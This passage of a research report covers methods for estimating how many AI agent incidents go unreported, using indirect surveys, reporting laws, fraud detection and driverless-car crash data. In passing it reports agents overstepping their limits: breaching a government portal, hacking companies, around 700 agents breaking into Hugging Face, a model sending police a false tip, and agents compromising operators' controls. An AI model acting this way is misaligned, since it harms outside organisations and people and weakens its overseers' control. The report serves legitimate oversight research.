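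That figure is very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 24 to 91 percent. The model also assumes that bribery is as common as each of the other offenses, and that managers are equally evasive whether or not the question involves a coin toss. A similar model for agent incidents would show whether evasion is a serious problem, even if the corrected percentage remained very rough.

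*The silence of corruption*, by Jensen and Rahman, used randomized response in a business survey in Bangladesh and concluded that traditional measures underreport corruption there. *Do indirect questions reduce lying about corruption?*, by Clarke, Friesenbichler and Wong (2015), found that evasive managers in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka distorted the answers to both direct and indirect questions. These managers were also less likely than others to refuse a question about corruption, possibly because refusing looks like an admission of guilt. A high response rate in a survey about AI agent incidents therefore does not necessarily mean that the answers are honest.

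Despite these problems, the Dutch government regularly used the technique to measure how often people broke regulations, according to Cruyff's *Multivariate analysis of randomized response data* (2008).

### Correcting careless and frightened answers

Atsusaka and Stevenson propose correcting the crosswise model with an anchor question, whose true answer researchers already know for the group as a whole. If the true share is zero, any positive estimate for the anchor reveals the careless answers:

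share answering at random = 2 × anchor estimate

corrected estimate = (raw estimate − anchor estimate) ÷ (1 − share answering at random)

If the raw estimate for concealed incidents is 12 percent and the anchor estimate is 5 percent, then 10 percent of respondents answered at random and the corrected estimate is 7.8 percent. With an anchor estimate of 8 percent, the corrected estimate would be 4.8 percent. Höglinger and Diekmann got both anchor estimates in a single survey, so a survey of agent incidents should use several anchors. Anchors are easy to find for companies because many facts about them are public. For instance, an interviewer could ask whether a privacy regulator has fined the firm and compare the estimate with the regulator's records.

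In *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding*, Schnapp instead asks respondents whether they answered at random and adjusts for those who say they did. The method works only if careless respondents answer this question carefully, and its first trial had only 103 participants.

Neither correction helps with people who understand the question and lie out of fear. Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, studied employees who fear retaliation for what they reveal. Their theory predicts that randomized response will get no more information from them than a direct question would. A frightened engineer can ignore the die and say no, which is always the safest answer.

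They recommend that the survey itself distort the answers, a design they call hard garbling. Suppose respondents answer a direct question on a computer, which changes a random fifth of all noes to yes before saving them. If the file contains 36 percent yeses, the true share is (0.36 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 20 percent. Even someone who always says no may be recorded as a yes, so a recorded yes is weak evidence against anyone. If the computer never stores the original answers, a court can't obtain them. With 1,000 truthful respondents, the standard error would be 1.9 points, smaller than in any of the designs above. But respondents would have to trust the software, and a company's lawyers may object to a system that deliberately records false admissions.

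### When this could work for agent incidents

All these designs become much less useful when the event is rare. The table assumes 1,000 respondents who follow the instructions perfectly. The sample multiple is how many times as many respondents a design needs to match the precision of truthful direct answers.

| Design | Standard error at 20% | Sample multiple | Standard error at 1% | Sample multiple |
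|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful direct answers | 1.3 points | 1 | 0.3 points | 1 |
| Forced response or crosswise model | 2.2 points | 3 | 1.8 points | 33 |
| Warner's spinner | 3.0 points | 5.7 | 2.8 points | 77 |
| List experiment | 6.6 points | 27 | 6.3 points | about 400 |

When the true share is 1 percent, nearly all the variation comes from the random device, which is as noisy as before. Warner's spinner would give a negative estimate more than a third of the time. Forced response would need about 52,000 companies to estimate that share to within half a point.

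Careless answers would make the estimate even worse. If 1 percent of companies had concealed an incident and 10 percent of respondents answered at random, the crosswise model would give 5.9 percent on average, almost six times the true rate. A larger sample would make researchers more confident in that figure without correcting it.

Indirect questions are therefore worth trying only for events that perhaps 5 to 10 percent or more of respondents have experienced. Researchers could reach that share by surveying companies that use agents heavily and asking one broad question about incidents in the past year, instead of separate questions about deleted data, stolen credentials and unauthorized payments. The respondent must also know about the incident, have a reason to hide it and understand the procedure. A security chief is more likely to meet these three conditions than the owner of a small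 shop, who may not know what the agent did last week.

Under those conditions, the method could estimate the reporting probability. Suppose 9 percent of heavy users say directly that they had an incident and disclosed it, while forced response with 1,000 companies suggests that another 9 percent concealed one. If each affected company had one incident, half of the noticed incidents were disclosed. Allowing for chance in the forced-response estimate gives a range of about 41 to 64 percent. The estimate is precise enough to be useful, but it excludes incidents that no one noticed.

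Before relying on such a figure, researchers should test the questions on companies known to have had an incident. They could use the more than 100 organizations that OpenAI warned in September 2026, if OpenAI or a trusted third party contacted them on the researchers' behalf. Half would get a direct question and half an indirect one, and the researchers would compare how many in each group admitted the incident. With only about 50 organizations in each group, the test could detect a difference of about 25 percentage points, but not the four-point advantage over face-to-face interviews that Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found. The survey should also include companies that have never used agents, because any incidents estimated for them must be false positives.

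## Reporting laws and sudden scrutiny as natural experiments

Even a well-designed survey depends on companies admitting that they left incidents unreported. A new reporting law can reveal past underreporting without such admissions. If a government starts fining companies for hiding incidents, and their reports triple while their agents stay the same, most earlier incidents must have gone unreported. Economists call this a natural experiment. An event outside the researchers' control changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, and the second group shows what would have happened without the change.

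### From a jump in reports to past silence

Suppose a regulator already accepts voluntary reports of agent incidents, and a new law makes reporting compulsory for some companies. Those companies' reports rise from 10 a month to 40. Over the same period, reports from comparable companies that the law doesn't cover rise from 10 a month to 12, perhaps because everyone is using agents more. Without the law, the covered companies would probably have filed 12 reports a month too, so the law multiplied their reports by 40 ÷ 12, or about 3.3.

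If the covered companies now report every incident they notice, they would have reported only 12 out of 40 under the old rules, or 30 percent. Some companies will ignore the law, so 30 percent is a maximum. The general formula is:

share reported before = share reported now × (old reports × growth in comparison group ÷ new reports)

If an audit shows that companies report only 60 percent of the incidents they notice even after the law, the share before the law was 0.6 × (10 × 1.2 ÷ 40), or 18 percent. The 40 monthly reports then represent about 67 noticed incidents. Allowing for 20 percent growth, companies noticed about 56 incidents a month before the law and reported 10 of them.

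Chance can greatly affect an estimate based on such small numbers. The 95 percent range for the 30 percent figure is 10 to 89 percent with one month of data before the law and one month after. It narrows to 22 to 41 percent with a year of data on each side.

The calculation also assumes that no other change affected only one group. The table shows how the estimate would differ if such a change had occurred, assuming full compliance with the law.

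| What else happened | Calculation | Share reported before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% |
| Covered companies' use of agents was growing faster and would have doubled their reports anyway | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% |
| 16 of the 40 reports are near misses, which companies never used to report | 12 ÷ 24 | 50% |
| Covered companies began searching harder and noticed twice as many incidents | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% of noticed incidents |
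| Covered companies became more careful and had a quarter fewer incidents | 12 ÷ 53 | 23% |
| Uncovered companies' reports rose only because of publicity about the law | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |

An analyst can check the trends by seeing whether the two groups' reports rose together in the years before the law, and by dividing reports by runs. If the definition has changed, the analyst can count only the new reports that meet the old one.

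A change in search effort is harder to rule out, because a company that fears a fine for missing incidents may start looking for them. This would change the explanation for the unreported incidents more than the total. At most 30 percent of all incidents reached the regulator before the law whether or not companies searched more afterward, but if they did, some of the rest were incidents that nobody had noticed, not ones the companies concealed. A law can also discourage searching if the duty to report begins only when a company discovers an incident, because not looking is then the easiest way to avoid reporting.

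A fall in the number of incidents is less of a problem, because the true share would then be below 30 percent and that figure would still be a valid maximum. If covered companies' agents became more dangerous, however, the method would wrongly count the additional incidents as evidence of earlier underreporting. Insurance claims or repair costs could reveal such a change, since a reporting law shouldn't affect them much.

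### What data-breach laws revealed

American states have been passing data breach reporting laws since California's in 2003. By the end of 2009, 45 states required companies to tell people when their personal information was lost or stolen. Because states acted in different years and wrote different rules, researchers have had many comparison groups.

The best-known study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), measures harm, using complaints from identity theft victims to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009. It compares the change in complaints in states that passed a disclosure law with the change over the same period in states without one. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent. An earlier version of the paper put the figure at 5.7 percent.

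In that version, Romanosky and colleagues explain that they didn't simply count breaches because companies disclose more of them once the law requires it. Breaches therefore appear to increase even if the law is preventing some. This means breach counts can't show whether a law reduces harm, but an analyst can use the jump in disclosures to estimate how many breaches went unreported before the law.

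The 6.1 percent figure may understate the laws' effect, because people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to complain to the FTC if someone then misuses their data. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled", and Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, objects to treating them as one policy when they differ so much in who must be told and how states enforce them. But an effect of this size hardly matters for estimating how many incidents go unreported. If a law reduced agent incidents by 6 percent, the 30 percent in the example would become 28 percent.

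In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) tried to estimate how many data breaches went unreported. They took about 1,500 publicly reported breaches from 2014 and 2015 and, within each of five sectors including finance and health care, compared the number per company across states with different reporting rules.

| Rule in the state | Effect on publicly reported breaches | 95% range |
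|---|---|---|
| The attorney general receives companies' notices and publishes them | +43% | +7% to +93% |
| The attorney general receives notices but doesn't publish them | +5% | −14% to +28% |
| Companies must also inform credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Companies needn't notify anyone if they judge harm to be unlikely | −21% | −35% to −3% |

Neither caps on fines nor customers' right to sue made a clear difference. Publication seems to have mattered much more than telling an official, which is a bad sign for AI laws that keep reports confidential. Publication also brought smaller breaches to light. In states where notices went to the attorney general but were neither published nor sent to credit agencies, the median reported breach affected 6,000 records, far more than in states that published notices.

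Bisogni and colleagues then calculated what would have happened in 2015 if every state had published notices, required companies to inform credit agencies and removed the exemption for harmless breaches. The model predicted 1,264 public breaches, but 781 were reported, so at most 62 percent became public. The true share must be lower, because the estimate leaves out breaches that companies would miss or illegally conceal even under the strictest rules.

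This estimate depends on the assumption that companies in the same sector suffer breaches equally often in every state. The state rules also overlap. A company based in Ohio has to follow California's rules for its Californian customers, and California may publish the notice. Some breaches at companies based in states with weak rules therefore become public anyway, which probably makes the measured effect of publication too small.

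The same researchers read the notices that four states published in 2014. Companies sent notices an average of 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after the breach itself. Reports in the first months of a new law will therefore mostly concern older incidents. An analyst should sort them by the date of discovery, when the duty to report begins, and keep any backlog separate.

### Companies that stayed silent despite a duty

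*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examined US listed companies, which were already required to tell investors about cyberattacks that materially damaged their business. Of 276 attacks on such companies between 2010 and 2015, the companies disclosed 143 themselves. In another 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing before an outsider revealed it. The companies treated the remaining 86 as immaterial.

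Companies withheld 47 of 190 material attacks, or 25 percent. But this counts only the withheld attacks that outsiders uncovered. If outsiders uncover one in five withheld attacks, companies withheld 235, or 62 percent of all material attacks. The data don't show which percentage is closer to the true one.

Amir and colleagues' own headline figure of 40 percent is their estimate of how strongly investors must already suspect an attack before managers will admit to one, not the share of attacks that companies conceal. They calculated it from share prices, which fell by 0.72 percent in the month after a company disclosed an attack and by 3.56 percent in the month after an outsider exposed one. Their model divides twice the first number by the second.

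The price difference suggests that companies hid their worst attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, but the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the data stolen suggest that the withheld attacks were more severe. Companies may likewise hide their most serious agent incidents, even though it is natural to assume that those are the most likely to become public. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers say that companies probably stay silent because lawsuits follow almost every disclosure.

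### Europe's 2018 data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains that the law requires organizations to notify a data protection authority of a breach, and to inform the people affected if the breach threatens their rights and freedoms. The Dutch authority received 20,881 notifications in 2018, about 15,000 of them after the law took effect, according to the privacy association IAPP (2019). The daily average rose from about 41 to about 68.

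The Netherlands had already imposed a similar duty in January 2016, so the 2018 law didn't suddenly replace voluntary reports with compulsory ones. The method in the worked example would imply that Dutch organizations had previously reported at most 60 percent of their breaches, but the increase may reflect publicity, fear of the new law or a habit of reporting harmless mistakes just in case. The law took effect in every EU country on the same day, so there is no obvious comparison group.

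The Netherlands could serve as a comparison for a country where the duty was new. If reports in that country rose fivefold while Dutch reports rose by two-thirds, the new duty would account for a threefold increase. The earlier count would be hard to find, though, because a country with no duty to report breaches may not have kept a register of them.

### How Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed hidden fraud

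Unlike the breach laws, which changed what companies disclosed, a sudden increase in scrutiny can reveal what nobody had detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the downfall of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. After the fraud scandal at its client Enron broke in late 2001, Andersen collapsed and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to check the old accounts, and journalists and investors were looking for similar frauds.

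Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 but came to light later. Since the clients couldn't have foreseen Andersen's collapse, it couldn't have influenced whether they committed those frauds. If Andersen's clients had been as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and the new scrutiny caught every case, then:

share of frauds normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate at former Andersen clients

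Dyck told the University of Toronto that fraud was detected about three times as often at former Andersen clients as at other companies. This implies that only about 33 percent of frauds are normally detected, with a 95 percent range of 24 to 45 percent. Dividing the known rate of fraud by this share suggests that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

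The comparison assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. Known frauds alone would not have been enough to test this, because a careless auditor's clients might have committed more fraud and been caught less often. But two of the measures were scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts, whether or not anyone caught it. The researchers also adjusted for industry, because Andersen had more clients in utilities and communications than its rivals.

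The other assumption, that the new scrutiny caught everything, is certainly false. About a quarter of the clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had little reason to expose his earlier mistakes. If the scrutiny caught three-quarters of the frauds, the normal detection rate would be 25 percent instead of 33. Other companies also faced more suspicion after Enron, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Both problems make the estimate of hidden fraud too low, so a third is best treated as the maximum share detected.

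The estimated detection rate also depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29 percent for securities fraud found through auditors, 34 percent for corrections to published accounts, and 52 percent for cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took enforcement action. The SEC figure may be higher partly because the experiment is weaker for those cases, since new auditors could do more to reveal bad accounting than to influence which cases the SEC pursued.

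### The AI reporting duties

Until recently, AI developers mostly decided for themselves when to disclose an agent incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then wrote to the government's general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment.

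By the end of November 2026, several governments had imposed or announced a duty to report.

| Rule | Who must report | Threshold | Deadline | Start | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | "Serious incidents", such as death, injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | August 2025 | The EU's AI Office |
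| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Almost the same as California's | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 | State officials |
| White House demand | Developers of advanced AI | Any "incidents involving their models" | Immediately | October 9, 2026 | Not yet settled |

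Illinois has passed a law similar to New York's, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. A separate part of the EU act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring. Incident reports for these systems go to national authorities, and developers and the businesses using the systems share the duty to report.

None of the laws creates a public list. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure. California exempted the reports from its public records law. Members of the public can submit reports there, and the state's emergency office will send a report to the Legislature and the governor.

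The White House's demand is the broadest and the vaguest. Curi and colleagues report that officials called it "not optional" but didn't explain how they would enforce it or what the penalties would be. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that within about a week, the administration put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, so a count under this definition would include some harmless escapes and leave out some harmful hijackings.

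### When a duty produces no record

California's law had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack, yet an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to the news site Mission Local, the law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

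The chair of the Assembly committee holding the hearing said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. A lack of reports could mean that nothing serious enough to report had happened or that companies had ignored their duty to report. Without reports to compare, the method can't show how much companies left unreported before 2026.

The EU's reporting threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta point out that the act's definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover the attack. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, though its guidance isn't binding. If companies report some incidents out of caution and leave out others on legal advice, the number of reports will depend on those decisions as well as on how many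 incidents occur.

US companies must tell investors about events that a reasonable investor would consider important. This general duty was not designed for AI incidents but can apply to them. To measure disclosure under this duty, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the following 12 months.

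Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3 percent, appeared in the filings. For another three, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation but did not properly describe the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing relevant. Chincholikar and Chawla checked for mistakes by reading all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents, and found no missed disclosures. The error rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, or roughly 20 missed disclosures, but even then more than 90 percent of the incidents would be absent from the filings.

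Most of these companies probably broke no rule. No US law specifically required them to report AI incidents during the study period, and a chatbot's offensive answer is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The incidents that appeared in the filings mostly had financial or legal consequences, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. The seven incidents disclosed at least indirectly included two of the 42 most severe, but these numbers are too small to show whether severity affected disclosure.

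Unlike the breach studies, this one starts with a known number of incidents, so it can directly measure the share that companies disclosed. But every incident in it had already become public, so the 1.3 percent is the share of public AI incidents that companies repeated to investors. The rate could be very different for incidents that weren't already public. The figure is most useful as a baseline. If the SEC introduced a specific rule on AI incidents, researchers could repeat the search and see how far the share rose.

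### Which AI rules could serve as experiments

The White House demand is the least useful of the new rules as a natural experiment. It applies to all the leading developers at once, and it came while several of them were still searching their old logs, so nobody will be able to separate its effect from the effect of those searches.

California's law covers a handful of companies with the most advanced models, but not small firms or open-weight developers. The two groups are too different to compare, because their use of agents and their ability to notice incidents are unlikely to have followed the same trend.

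New York's law will cover many of the same companies as California's, with almost the same definition, so it is unlikely to reveal many incidents that previously went unreported. It could show whether a shorter deadline speeds up reports, if officials record when companies discovered each incident. Even much faster reporting after discovery might not help victims much. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, which the company detected in late September and disclosed to the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have affected only the time between detection and disclosure, the shortest part of the delay. Matias and Zhang add that New York's law gives some organizations an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file.

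The EU's rules for high-risk systems offer a better comparison, because one company may use agents both for hiring, which the rules cover, and for marketing, which they mostly don't. If the company's reports about hiring agents jumped when the reporting duty began but those about marketing agents didn't, a general change in its monitoring probably wouldn't explain the jump. Researchers would need access to the confidential reports, or at least monthly totals for each type of use. They would also need voluntary reports from before the duty began, and few companies have filed any.

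State breach laws could provide some data sooner. Every US state has one, and an agent that exposes customers' personal information can trigger it just as a hacker can. Where attorneys general publish companies' notices, researchers could search them for incidents involving agents. They could also compare states with strict and lenient rules, as Bisogni and colleagues did. The notices would cover only a small part of the problem, because most known attacks by rogue agents exposed no personal data.

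Legislators could make future reporting laws much easier to learn from. They could open a voluntary reporting channel a year before the duty begins, to provide an earlier count for comparison. They could also phase in the duty, starting with a randomly chosen half of the companies and adding the rest six months later. If the law applied only to companies with at least 250 employees, researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold. GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training and testing, which regulators would need to count separately.

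Researchers may not have to wait for a new law if an event like Andersen's collapse happens among companies that use agents. The searches that developers began in July 2026 were a similar surge in scrutiny, but several of the largest companies started within weeks of one another, leaving few comparable companies under normal scrutiny. A more useful event would be the sudden failure of a company that monitors agents for hundreds of businesses. Its customers would have to hire new monitoring companies, which would probably recheck the old logs. Suppose these customers found 30 earlier incidents per million runs over the next year, while similar businesses with other monitoring companies found six. The normal detection rate would then be at most 20 percent, provided that the failed company's customers had not had more incidents than the other businesses. That might not be true, because weak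 monitoring could have let faulty agents run for longer.

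## Driverless cars as a test of incident estimates

Driverless car crashes are much better documented than AI agent incidents. American companies that run driverless cars have had to report crashes for years, and regulators publish the federal reports. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Researchers can therefore check a database built from press coverage against mandatory reports and calculate crashes per mile, but outsiders can't yet do either for AI agents.

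### What companies have to report

California was the first to require crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars on public roads. Since 2014, these companies have had to report any crash that causes injury or property damage, however slight, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Companies also had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many miles they drove each year.

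The 2018 rules required crash and mileage reports only for cars with testing permits, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies reported crashes by cars in commercial service anyway, but their mileage reports could leave those cars out, so dividing crashes by miles could make the cars look more dangerous than they were. New rules issued in April 2026 require crash reports and total mileage for all cars with permits, whether for testing or commercial service.

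The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports nationwide since 2021. Its order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A company's duty to report begins when it hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Penalties for late or false reports can reach $27,874 a day per violation.

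On June 16, 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold for reporting driverless-car crashes. Companies now have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a collision with someone outside a car, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They report other crashes monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the driverless car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. If another car bumps a driverless one and does $500 of damage, the company no longer has to tell NHTSA. NHTSA later explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reports of minor bumps were less likely to give it useful information.

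Nobody appears to have published how many crashes this change removed, but the total still rose. The California State Assembly reports 927 crashes nationwide in the 12 months before June 2026, almost exactly the first year under the new threshold. That is well over a third of all the crashes reported since 2021. The cars were also driving much more. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and their total had reached 271 million by June 2026.

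The share of Waymo's reported crashes in which both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour fell from 45 percent in an earlier version of Waymo's figures to 41 percent in the data through June 2026. The new threshold was expected to lower this share and may explain the drop, but expansion into new cities could also explain it. Crashes in which an airbag deployed give a more consistent series, because every version of the order covered them.

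NHTSA still doesn't collect mileage. It says the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and that adding mileage would increase the reporting burden. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others.

Even a strict duty to report doesn't guarantee an honest account. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. The crash was in the records, but they could have left out the dragging, which was the worst part.

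### Checking a press-based database against mandatory reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether the AI Incident Database could show how the danger from driverless cars was changing. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology. When health agencies can't count infections accurately, they may still be able to tell whether a disease is rare, spreading or established. The study uses six phases:

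- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion
- endemic and unmitigated (a steady, high level)
- endemic and mitigated (a steady, lower level)
- rare and mitigated

The database held 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, based on 565 reports. Abraham and colleagues assigned each month to a phase based on how the level of incidents compared with the average and on the three-month trend. They then applied the same rules to the collisions that companies had to report to California's DMV, and compared the results from January 2019 onward.

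The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months. Some matches would occur by luck. If one source puts 40 percent of months in a phase and the other puts 20 percent there, they will coincide on that phase in 8 percent of months even if they are unrelated. Adding this up over all the phases gives an expected agreement of 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds chance:

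kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so one could infer almost nothing from the database about the phases in the mandatory reports. Delays in press coverage don't explain this, because shifting one series of monthly counts by up to six months raised its correlation with the other only from 0.12 to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

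The test was somewhat harsh on the database, which had no incidents in 46 of the study's reported 85 months of comparison (the stated dates span 74). The DMV data had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match, and the highest possible kappa was about 0.40. But even in the other 39 months, the phases agreed only 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The two sources also measured different things. The database included crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while most of the DMV's collisions were probably too minor for the press to cover. Because the database had at most four incidents in any month, one extra news story could change the phase. Some of the disagreement would therefore remain even if journalists had no bias toward dramatic crashes. An agent incident database divided into narrow categories would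 have the same problem with small numbers.

Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of experts interpret the data instead. They tried this themselves by reading the database's reports without the DMV figures. They excluded the Teslas and the small tests outside California, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of crashes depends mainly on miles driven. They then looked for signs of new or expanding services and picked out three events: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in California by June 2022, and its withdrawal after the crash in October 2023.

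According to Abraham and colleagues, this reading recovered changes that the statistics had missed. The breaks in the DMV series closest to the two Cruise events came six months and two months before them, so the match is only approximate. The readers also knew the industry's history, which makes this a weak test of what a panel could do with an unfamiliar technology. A better test would give the database to several experts separately and score their answers against records they hadn't seen.

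The study acknowledges that the reading identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each one was. Even with mileage, the data couldn't show whether each car had become more or less dangerous. Database incidents per million miles fell between December 2020 and November 2024, but a fall that large could easily have happened by chance.

### Crashes that human drivers don't report

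Whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers depends partly on another unknown number, the crashes that human drivers don't report. A driverless taxi's sensors record even a small bump, and its operator may have to report it, while two human drivers who bump each other may leave without telling anyone.

*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives the official US estimates of how many crashes are missing from police records. It estimates that the records omit 59.7 percent of crashes that only damage property, 31.9 percent of crashes that injure someone, and no fatal crashes. Among injured people, the records omit 34 percent of those with minor injuries and 6 percent of those with serious ones. These figures include crashes that drivers reported but police didn't write up because the damage was below the state's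 threshold, which ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii.

The estimates rely partly on a 2009–2010 survey of about 2,300 households that had been in a crash in the previous year. For vehicles whose occupants were unhurt, the survey suggested that only 36 percent of cases went unreported to police. But insurers' records contained many more damaged vehicles than the survey implied, so Blincoe and colleagues used those records and arrived at the higher figure. A survey of agent incidents could produce a similar undercount, and there may be no insurance records to correct it.

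The same survey makes it possible to test capture-recapture against a known answer. Respondents had told the police about 64.2 percent of these cases, their insurer about 78.8 percent, and both about 58.4 percent. Someone who had only the police and insurance lists would estimate that 2.0 percent of cases were on neither:

20.4 (insurer only) × 5.8 (police only) ÷ 58.4 (both) = 2.0

The survey found 15.3 percent. The formula would miss most of the hidden cases because people who tell one organization usually tell the other.

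### How the adjustment changes Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. The human figure already includes an adjustment for the 32 percent of injury crashes missing from police records:

adjusted rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

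Multiplying 3.77 by 0.68 recovers the police-reported rate of about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 74 percent lower. Over 271.3 million miles, the adjustment raises the number of injury crashes avoided from about 513 to 841. The table shows the effect of other assumptions.

| Share of human injury crashes unreported | Human crashes per million miles | Human rate ÷ Waymo rate | Waymo's reduction |
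|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 3.8 | 74% |
| 20% | 3.20 | 4.8 | 79% |
| 32% (national estimate) | 3.77 | 5.6 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 7.7 | 87% |

Waymo warns that the national share may not apply to its cities, and it can't easily give a margin of error for that share. Its cars still look safer in every row. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries, both without any adjustment. Since police records contain nearly all serious injuries, the serious-injury comparison hardly depends on how many crashes go unreported.

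The adjustment matters much more for minor crashes. If 59.7 percent of property-damage crashes are unreported, the true human rate is 2.5 times the recorded one. Waymo's page lists this share as 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another, citing Blincoe and colleagues both times. The 69.7 percent figure appears to be a mistake, and using it would raise the adjusted human rate by a third.

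IIHS researchers removed driverless crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. This left only 22 percent of 736 crashes from several companies. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. If the same 22 percent applied to Waymo's cars, counting all their reported crashes would have put their crash rate about 45 percent above the human rate.

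### What applies to software agents

Comparisons between agents and human workers need the same care. Suppose an agent's logs show 6 wrong refunds per 10,000 customer requests, while a company's records show 4 per 10,000 for its human staff. If managers recorded only a third of the staff's mistakes, the staff's true rate was 12 per 10,000, twice the agent's logged rate. The company could check this by auditing a random sample of past refunds from both the agent and the staff, using the same definition of a mistake.

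Reporting rules for agents could also copy the federal order's use of physical facts as triggers. A company can tell whether an airbag deployed without having to decide whether the crash was "critical". Comparable triggers for agents might be that someone had to restore data from a backup, or that an agent logged in to an outside organization's system without permission.

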